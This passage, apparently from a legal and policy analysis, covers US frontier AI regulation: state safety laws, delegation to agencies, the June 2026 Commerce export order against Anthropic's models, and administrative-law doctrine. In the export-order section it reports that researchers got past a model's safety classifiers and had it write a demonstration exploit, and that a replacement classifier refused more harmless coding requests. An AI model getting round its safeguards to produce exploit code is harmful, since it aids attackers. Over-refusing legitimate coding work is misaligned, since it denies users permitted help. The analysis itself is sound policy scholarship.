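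The proposal still needs delegation, because an official has to decide whether a private regulator is achieving the outcome. Officials can count the accidents of driverless cars, but they have no comparable figure for the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon. The license decision for that risk would rest on expert judgment, which companies could dispute in court. Hadfield also says that each market needs enough customers to support competition. There are few frontier developers, and a private regulator with two clients would find it hard to fail either.

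Hadfield would begin with something simpler, a national registry. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers confidentially disclose the size of their most advanced models, the training data, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could stop a dangerous one by suspending its registration. The registry was originally meant only to give officials the information they need to regulate sensibly, but a power to suspend registration comes close to the licensing that Londoño rejects.

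### How three states divided the work

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that share much of their text. Each uses the 10^26-operation threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The safety frameworks they require must address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The laws differ more in who may add to these duties.

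| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write rules | Emergency services office, only to accept equivalent federal incident rules | Office in the state's financial regulator, to implement the act | No general power | Commerce and its AI center, broadly |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
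| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly | Every six months, by a licensed auditor |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, with each day a new violation |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves almost nothing to agencies. The state's Department of Technology reviews the main definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. Lawmakers foresaw the weakness of this arrangement, writing in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that California may then need more legislation.

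SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including testing, security and incident response. Bullock points out that a company can do this without revealing anything useful. xAI complied with a brief, general document, and no California official can demand a better one. The act also fines developers that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their promises vague. Bullock's evidence is one company's document from the law's first five months, and he says that competitors' frameworks were typically more detailed. This shows how little the law requires, but it doesn't show that other developers will do as little.

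New York has gone further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments the following March made the duties more precise and brought them close to California's list, but still gave broad rulemaking power to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the department's new AI office, funded by developer fees, among the law's advances over California's.

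The amending bill in the New York State Senate (2026) requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each subject, so a document like xAI's would be easier to challenge in New York once the act takes effect in January 2027. The office may also adopt rules to implement the act, and it "may consider" additional reporting and publication requirements. It is much less clear whether the office could set minimum safety standards, and a developer would surely argue that the power to consider a requirement does not include the power to impose it.

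In May 2026 the act's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced another bill in the New York State Senate, apparently to fill a gap. It would order the office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review them every year. This would be a real delegation of safety policy. Bullock doubts, for constitutional as well as practical reasons, that a state financial regulator could police Californian software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department.

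Illinois followed in July 2026 with what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies as the first state requirement for yearly independent audits. The law gives no agency express power to write rules for the audits. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence". Accountants have used the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" for decades and their profession has written standards to accompany it, but frontier AI auditors have no comparable standards yet.

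Bullock predicts that this will lead to lenient audits. Because developers choose and pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome, until only the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit deters a company from hiring one that will approve anything. He thinks the drafting is good and attributes the problem to Illinois's lack of capacity to run a technical auditing program for companies in other states.

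The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate sent to the house, prohibits financial interests between the developer and the auditor and payment that depends on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy. These rules would prevent crude corruption, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor the next year. Since that version starts the audits in 2028, Bullock's argument remains a prediction, though a plausible one.

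Under the senate's version, even a careful, honest auditor could approve a thin framework, because the audit covers compliance with the act, including whether the developer has published a framework and followed it. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the auditor would also judge whether the framework was adequate, and Commerce could set a minimum standard for it.

### The risks of delegation

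Rulemaking power helps only if officials want to use it. Bullock admits that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns and might not make the work a priority. He argues that a statute would still be worth having, because a later official, or Lutnick himself after a frightening incident, could use the powers at once. This argument holds for the duties in the statute itself, since developers would have to publish and report whether or not Commerce wrote any rules. It is less convincing for audits, because only licensed auditors could do them, and the requirement would have no effect if the center never issued licenses. Meanwhile, the states could not enforce their own development rules for three years.

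Capture is a particular worry with AI because the industry has asked for regulation. Amon remarks that oil executives do not call for climate policy in this way, and that the AI industry's support makes agreement easier but raises the risk that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Hadfield accepts that private regulators would face the same pressure, but argues that they would resist it at least as well as public officials because they would have better funding and would lose their whole business if the government found them failing. Her argument assumes that the government would act against a regulator that powerful companies like. Writing every duty into a statute doesn't remove the risk, because companies lobby legislatures too. CSIS reports that fierce opposition forced mandatory evaluation out of New York's bill.

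Delegation also gives companies more to sue over, a risk Bullock takes seriously. He notes that the federal draft does not clearly require a developer to fix problems that an auditor finds. The center might try to fill the gap with a rule, but he would much rather have Congress write the duty into the act, because courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. So even a strong supporter of rulemaking wants the central obligation in the statute, and he disagrees with advocates of fixed duties mainly about who should set and update the technical standards.

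### The facts in dispute

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Whether a new statute is needed depends partly on how far existing law reaches AI models, including whether the powers used in June can support lasting rules. Bullock's confidence in rulemaking depends on courts upholding a major AI rule if Congress had clearly authorized it, and on agencies winning often enough to make the effort worthwhile. Supporters of delegation also expect agencies to keep up with the technology better than legislatures, which is true only if writing a rule and defending it in court takes less time than passing an amendment.

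Advocates of fixed duties expect that a new administration could repeal or ignore an agency rule more easily than an act of Congress. They also expect duties written into a statute to hold up better in court, although companies and the federal government can challenge state AI laws too.

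## Whether existing law reaches AI models: the June 2026 export order

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic is the clearest test so far of whether an agency can use an older statute to control a frontier model. Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 law that authorizes its export regulations. The order, a single letter, took two of the world's most capable models off the market within hours. No court decided whether it was lawful, and there are good reasons to doubt that it was.

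### Eighteen days in June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had seemed to rule out such a measure. Section 3(c) of his June 2 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaimed any intent to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order called for a voluntary system. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", and developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they released such a model to other trusted partners. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation.

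That disclaimer covers only section 3 of the order. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority, so Commerce could use its export powers without violating the order, even if the public thought the President had promised otherwise.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable to everyone, with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

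The two sides gave very different accounts of what Amazon had found. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller finding, in which the researchers prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that less capable models found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, recalling Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Commerce published no evidence of its own, so outsiders could not compare the two accounts.

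The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

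On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a license, but left the restriction on Fable in place. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that he cited "significant progress" in daily talks and a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On June 30 he withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its most advanced models, a share of its computing power for testing, and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

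The episode shows that the government can use export powers very quickly. Commerce acted three days after the models went on sale, without a proposal, a comment period or a vote. Its action also reached further than the export law behind it, since American customers inside the United States lost access to both models too.

### The letter and the provisions Commerce cited

Commerce normally controls exports through published rules and a public list of items. With an "is informed" letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, instead privately tells one company that it needs a license for a certain kind of transaction, effective immediately. Commerce sent such a letter to Nvidia in 2022. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually concern particular buyers who may be involved in developing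 weapons of mass destruction, and that they often come before broader public restrictions. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national, which was unprecedented.

Lutnick cited one provision of the statute and one of the regulations under it. The statutory provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. In a June 18 letter, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked whether Commerce had completed an interagency and public notice process before using this provision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They read § 4817(b)(2)(B) to require that process before the department identifies a technology for control.

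It apparently had not. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee the next month that "is informed" letters do not need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications get, according to S&P Global (2026). That may be true of these letters in general, but if the four members read the statute correctly, it is a poor defense of this one, because Commerce relied on the section that contains the requirement.

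The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in "military-intelligence" use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports of what Mythos could do gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing such use. But a rule about a few hostile countries does not obviously justify requiring a license for a Canadian programmer. Commerce could reply that a Chinese or Russian intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian online, and that Anthropic had admitted it could not tell its users apart. That is a reasonable policy argument, but accepting it as a legal one would let BIS turn any control aimed at a few countries into a worldwide one whenever a company sells over the internet.

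### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The export regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. To justify the order, Commerce would have to show that the models were items it could control and that Anthropic exported them whenever it let a foreigner use them.

The weights would be the easiest thing to control, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule took that approach. But Anthropic's weights stay on its servers when customers use Claude. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would therefore affect only foreign employees who work with them, possibly including the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

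In the June 2026 order, Commerce named the models themselves, which it had never done before. Mayer Brown notes that ECRA defines "technology" as necessary for the development, production or use of something else, and that Lutnick did not identify that other item. A court would probably ask the government to identify it.

A company can export an item by sending or taking it out of the country. It can also make a "deemed export" by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives neither the model nor its technology, because the user types a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the underlying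 technology, so a brief look at an item may not be enough, and potential access alone is not a release.

BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter, and the software industry had relied on them for years. Commerce can change its position, but a company could fairly object that it had no notice of the change until 5:21 p.m. on a Friday.

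The regulations on ordinary software point the same way. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people practically cannot read. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Someone who only uses Fable gets even less than object code.

Opponents of the order also rely on the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take it as a sign that existing law does not give BIS this power. This is their weakest argument, because legislators often write a bill to remove doubt, and courts give little weight to a pending bill when they interpret an older statute.

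Commerce has two arguments of its own. One is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories have extracted its models' abilities this way. If answers can transfer a model's abilities abroad, then giving someone access to the model does more than let them look at it. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can also reverse-engineer object code, yet BIS does not treat sharing object code as a deemed export. Distillation also takes far more queries than an ordinary customer sends. It might justify strict limits on bulk use by unknown foreign accounts, but it is a weak reason to cut off a lawyer who asks Fable to summarize a contract.

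Rozenshtein suggests it would be better to argue that some of Fable's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover certain equipment and software for cyberattacks, and "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use them. If Fable explained to a foreign user how to build such a tool, the answer would arguably be technology, and Anthropic would certainly have released it. This argument would avoid the dispute about access.

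But the argument covers only dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were letting such answers through, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick also did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. A letter limited to help with specified cyberattack tools would have been much easier to defend.

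The Treasury Department already uses another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. The Harvard essay argues that this act would be an even weaker basis for the export order. Fable's answers might fall under the act's exemption for informational materials, and the emergency declaration that fits best concerns foreign technology coming into the United States rather than exports.

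Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" three days after the letter arrived, before its text was public. The Harvard essay, written with the text available, concluded that the authority was "novel and uncertain". The Harvard assessment seems right for the order as Commerce wrote it. In an ordinary review, judges would probably have rejected the idea that every answer to a foreigner is an export. They might well have accepted a control on weights, or on outputs that help with a listed weapon.

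### Why a court might not have stopped it

Section 4821(a) of ECRA exempts Commerce's functions under the act from judicial review under the APA and from its notice-and-comment requirements. A company therefore cannot argue that an export order is arbitrary and capricious, or ask for the usual APA remedy of vacatur. ECRA also has no expiry date, unlike the Defense Production Act. Before 2018, export control statutes lapsed from time to time, and presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers.

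Companies can still argue that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Courts allowed such suits long before the APA existed, but the suits are very hard to win. The leading example is the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). Commerce had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts to buyers on the department's blacklist, and FedEx paid $500,000 to settle. FedEx then sued over the department's view that a carrier can be liable for helping with an illegal export without knowing it was illegal.

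The D.C. Circuit accepted that ECRA doesn't prevent all review, but it refused to give FedEx anything like review under the APA, which Congress had deliberately withheld. A challenger has to show that the agency violated a clear and specific command in the statute, and ordinary mistakes of law or fact are not enough. The court repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and ruled against FedEx. That year it also ruled for the government in another *ultra vires* challenge to Commerce's powers under ECRA, over whether the department may restrict exports to foreign companies that violate human rights (D.C. Circuit, 2022).

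Both decisions came before *Loper Bright*, but that case probably would not have helped Anthropic much, because an *ultra vires* challenger must show that the agency's reading was indefensible, not just that a judge would prefer another. The Supreme Court repeated the Hail Mary comparison in 2025 in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. Moloney (2025) worried that the courts' rollback of agency power would hurt BIS in particular, because it depends on broad terms such as "national security". ECRA's exemption from APA review gives the bureau considerable protection against that rollback.

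The exemption changes which arguments matter. The most persuasive objections to the June order concern the meaning of "release" and the bureau's old opinions on cloud services, which are mostly matters of Commerce's own regulations and practice. A company would struggle to argue that misreading a regulation violates a clear command from Congress. The House members' question about skipped procedure might have had more force in court because it rests on a specific step in the statute.

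Some courts may not allow even that much. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Congress had in effect barred courts from reviewing Commerce's functions under ECRA. The court reasoned that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, which the APA normally provides but ECRA withdraws. A California developer would therefore do better to sue in Washington, D.C.

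FedEx also made a constitutional claim, arguing that holding it liable without knowledge violated due process, and the trial court considered that claim before rejecting it. Anthropic might have claimed that the export order was retaliation for its speech, as it did over the Pentagon's supply chain designation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindicating his decision to expel the company from the Pentagon, which would have been useful evidence, though Commerce would have pointed to Amazon's report as an independent reason for the order.

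Anthropic complied the same day and spent the next two and a half weeks negotiating rather than suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for litigators, sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington. Members of Legion's development team live in Canada and had lost access to Fable overnight. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

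Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order exceeded both ECRA and the emergency powers act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. It asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told reporters he worried about the precedent because Commerce could do the same to OpenAI or anyone else.

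The judge never ruled on these arguments. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, and *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case. The order lasted 18 days, while the government normally gets 60 days to answer a complaint. Unless a judge grants emergency relief, Commerce can impose a short export order, get what it wants and withdraw it before a court rules.

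The June order is weak evidence that existing law covers frontier models. It remains undecided whether a hosted model is "technology", whether access to it is a release, and whether Commerce may skip the process in § 4817. The episode does show that a developer may comply with an order of doubtful legality because fighting it would take longer and cost more. Commerce could get a firmer legal basis by publishing a control. Mayer Brown suggests a special holding category in the export list, so that every developer would at least know what level of ability concerns the government.

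### Licensing without a statute

Other developers adjusted quickly. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. In early July, the administration approved a broad launch.

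No published rule required any of this. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the President has in effect taken control of frontier releases without explicit authority from Congress. The government now influences when a company may release a model and who gets it first. Conner considers the arrangement "voluntary" in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. He also thinks secrecy makes it easy to abuse, and imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other.

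When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if its developer stays outside the voluntary process. His answer suggests that the process is close to a requirement. Kessler also told the committee that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases, though he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

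Still, the arrangement differs legally from licensing because a company could ignore the framework without breaking the law until Commerce sent it a letter. Conner's strongest evidence also covers only two companies over one summer, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate on a model with advanced abilities. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily if they disclose their reasons and the company can go to court.

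The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework by August 1 and has kept it secret. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson who said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group asked for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the program. It objected that new models were being reviewed in secret while Congress debated related legislation.

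Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director told the group on October 30 that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The office invoked three exemptions for it, including the one for classified material, although the spokesperson's remark suggested that at least part of the framework was not classified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

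The judge in this lawsuit has to decide only whether the government may keep the records secret. Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would give the public the text of the framework but would not settle whether any statute supports it or whether Commerce had the power to issue the June order.

Companies made further, more public promises on September 29, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The law firm Arnold & Porter describes its commitments as voluntary. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The administration expects minimum standards for their internal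 controls by January 31, 2027.

The Great American AI Act draft and the Illinois law both make outside audits one of the main duties, so the accord could deliver part of what supporters of legislation want, and sooner. But no statute requires a company to keep its auditor or specifies what the government should do if the auditor finds a serious problem.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Companies rarely ask for a law that would let the government stop their products, but such a statute would probably give Anthropic written standards and a realistic way to appeal.

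Without one, a developer that declines to cooperate takes a considerable risk. Commerce could send it the same kind of letter Anthropic received. The developer would have to either withdraw its model or keep selling it and face criminal penalties, while its lawyers tried to persuade a judge that Commerce had clearly defied Congress. Most companies would negotiate, as Anthropic did.

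## Whether courts would uphold a major AI rule

No judge ruled on the June export order, and Congress had exempted export controls from most judicial review. An agency that issued a binding AI rule under almost any other statute would face an ordinary lawsuit, and a major rule would have a fair chance of reaching the Supreme Court. The outcome would depend mostly on how explicitly Congress had authorized the agency's choice, and on how explicit the justices expect that authorization to be when a rule has very large effects.

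### Express delegations after Loper Bright

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still openly give agencies discretion, and the Court cited statutes that do so. One required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define which defects "could create a substantial safety hazard" and so must be reported by companies. Another let the Labor Secretary decide which paid companions of elderly or infirm people fall outside the wage laws. A third directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to study the health effects of power plant emissions and regulate them if it found this "appropriate and necessary".

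Judges are lenient when they review rules made under grants like these, so an agency that stays within its grant and reasons sensibly can win even if the judge would have chosen a different definition.

The Court did not explain how to tell a grant of discretion from a phrase that is merely unclear. In *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, published in the New York University Law Review, Hickman and Wildermuth propose that judges start with the clause that gives the agency its rulemaking power. They sort these clauses into specific, general and hybrid delegations.

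A specific delegation names the subject of the rules. In the Affordable Care Act, for instance, Congress told the health secretary to set criteria for certifying insurance plans and listed eight that the secretary had to include. A delegation can be very broadly worded and still count as specific, because Congress chose the topic. A two-sentence section of the tax code, for example, lets the Treasury write the rules for corporate groups that file a joint return, including rules that differ from those for companies that file separately.

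A general delegation, also called housekeeping authority, is not limited to a particular subject. The Clean Water Act contains a typical one, which lets the head of the EPA issue the regulations necessary to carry out his functions. Drafters usually put such clauses among a statute's administrative provisions, away from the duties and prohibitions. A hybrid delegation has the same open wording but appears in a section on a particular subject. For example, the Clean Air Act's section on engines in boats, heavy equipment and small tools lists pollutants and factors for the EPA to consider, and lets it issue the rules it needs to enforce the section's standards.

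Hickman and Wildermuth would apply the lenient review to specific and hybrid delegations. Under a general delegation, judges would decide for themselves what the statute means, though they might give weight to an agency view that was thorough and consistent. An agency could use its general power to clear up an ambiguity, but not to create a duty that a judge could not find in the statute.

No court has to follow this proposal. The Supreme Court has not used these labels in this way, and Hickman and Wildermuth concede that Congress has not carefully followed such drafting conventions. But the proposal fits the Court's examples, none of which is a general delegation, and some judges are already stricter. In 2024 a federal court in Texas struck down the Federal Trade Commission's ban on noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival, because it concluded that the commission's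 general clause did not authorize any binding rules of that kind.

For AI, sorting delegations into general and specific mostly separates old statutes from new bills. The Defense Production Act has a general clause that lets the President issue regulations he considers appropriate to carry out the act, and it does not single out AI models. The Great American AI Act draft would specifically delegate to Commerce the power to set the minimum quality of developers' safety documents. A judge who followed Hickman and Wildermuth would decide independently whether the Defense Production Act covers an AI model, but would mostly ask whether Commerce's quality standard was reasonable.

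### The major questions cases before 2026

Courts read even a specific delegation narrowly when an agency claims an enormous power. In 2000 the Supreme Court refused to read the food and drug laws as covering tobacco, because it doubted that Congress would have delegated such an important decision so obscurely. At the time, this reasoning was a small part of *Chevron* analysis. By January 2022 the Court was using it independently, to block the workplace safety agency's vaccination rule, which affected 84 million Americans. The agency had relied on its power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions".

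Later that year, the Court gave the major questions doctrine its name and fullest statement in *West Virginia v. EPA*. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA set limits for power plants according to the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had normally based its limits on what a plant could do to run more cleanly, but it then read the phrase to include shifting electricity production away from coal across the country. The words could have had that meaning, but the Court demanded clear authorization and did not find it in a vague phrase that the EPA was using in a new way. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court held that the Education Secretary's power to "waive or modify" student aid rules during an emergency did not let him cancel $430 billion in loans.

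The justices look for four signs that an agency has overreached: it finds a new power in an old statute, it used to read the statute more narrowly, the subject lies outside its expertise, or it relies on vague or indirect wording. A rule that licensed frontier models under an old statute would show most of these signs. Expertise would be less of a problem for the Commerce Department, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models.

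Commerce could also argue that the question is not major, because the rule would bind only a handful of companies. That argument would probably fail, since a court would count the businesses that rely on those companies' products. The challenger could also cite the pending AI bills as evidence that the question is politically important.

### The tariff decision

President Trump's tariffs tested the major questions doctrine. In 2025 he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from every trading partner, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. He relied on the act's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, but the act's list of powers does not include the words "tariff" or "duty". On February 20, 2026, six justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize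 tariffs.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote for all six justices in the majority on the statute's text. The government could not point to any federal statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. When Congress lets a President set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and limits the amount, the duration or the procedure. But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of his opinion that rested on the major questions doctrine, according to SCOTUSblog's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump (Tariffs)*.

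Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because the government lost under ordinary interpretation. She noted that the key provision's nine verbs and eleven objects combine into 99 presidential powers, and that none of the 98 besides the disputed one raises revenue. Jackson added that judges should also read the committee reports, which showed that Congress meant to let Presidents freeze and control foreign property.

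Gorsuch and Barrett agreed on the result but not on what the doctrine is. Gorsuch sees it as enforcing the Constitution's grant of lawmaking power to Congress, so an official who claims an extraordinary power must show clear authority for it. Barrett called it an ordinary way of reading a text in context, since a sensible reader expects Congress to make big decisions itself. She would accept less obvious clues that Congress had delegated such a decision. An agency defending an AI rule would have more arguments under her version, because it could use a statute's history and surrounding provisions to make up for general wording.

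Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He accepted the doctrine but thought Congress had been clear enough, because President Nixon had imposed tariffs in 1971 under an earlier statute with the same words and an appeals court had upheld them. He also found it odd to let a President block all imports from China but not impose a one-dollar tariff on them.

### Emergencies, foreign affairs and the strength of the doctrine

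In the tariff case, the government argued that emergency statutes should be exempt from the major questions doctrine because Congress writes them broadly so that Presidents can respond to the unexpected. Roberts rejected this argument, as a majority of the Court had already done in *Nebraska*. Declaring an AI emergency would therefore not exempt a President's rules from the doctrine, although it might let him use statutes that require a declaration.

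Whether the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs is less settled. Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute and should not start. Roberts answered that the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, whatever its effects abroad. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) concludes that foreign affairs are "not a safe harbor" and that companies fighting export restrictions can now use the doctrine.

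A company challenging an AI export control can argue that the major questions doctrine applies, but only three justices endorsed Roberts's view that it covers foreign affairs. Three others would exempt foreign affairs, and Kagan's group does not use the doctrine at all. The company would therefore have to win some votes through ordinary statutory interpretation, as the importers did in the tariff case. Roberts also acknowledged that Congress may wish to delegate a great deal in foreign affairs and national security. Dreeben (2026) points out in *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs* that this leaves the doctrine's supporters room to reunite in a later case.

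Some lawyers think the tariff decision weakened the major questions doctrine everywhere. Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided any part of the case differently without the doctrine, and that Barrett's support for it now looks nominal. May and Myers (2026), in *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*, also caution law teachers against treating the case as a straightforward major questions decision. By contrast, Crowell & Moring's *Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026) advises challengers that a majority of the Court is still willing to use the doctrine, if not in every case.

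Crowell & Moring's advice seems sounder for a domestic AI rule. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented in the tariff case but defended the major questions doctrine. With Roberts and Gorsuch, they would make five votes for it even if Barrett's version added nothing to ordinary statutory interpretation. Levin's view fits export controls better, because the three dissenters would probably side with the government there.

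The challenger's lawyers would therefore describe the rule as economic regulation of American companies, while the government would describe it as protection against foreign adversaries, and both could be right. A rule requiring developers to keep foreign intelligence services from stealing model weights more plausibly counts as a foreign affairs rule than one requiring them to test whether their models give self-harm advice.

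### Nondelegation after Consumers' Research

Even when Congress has clearly granted an agency a power, a challenger can argue that the Constitution did not allow Congress to grant it. The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, but had not set a maximum. The Court held 6–3 that this instruction satisfied the "intelligible principle" test, reasoning that "sufficient" limits how much the commission may collect as well as how little.

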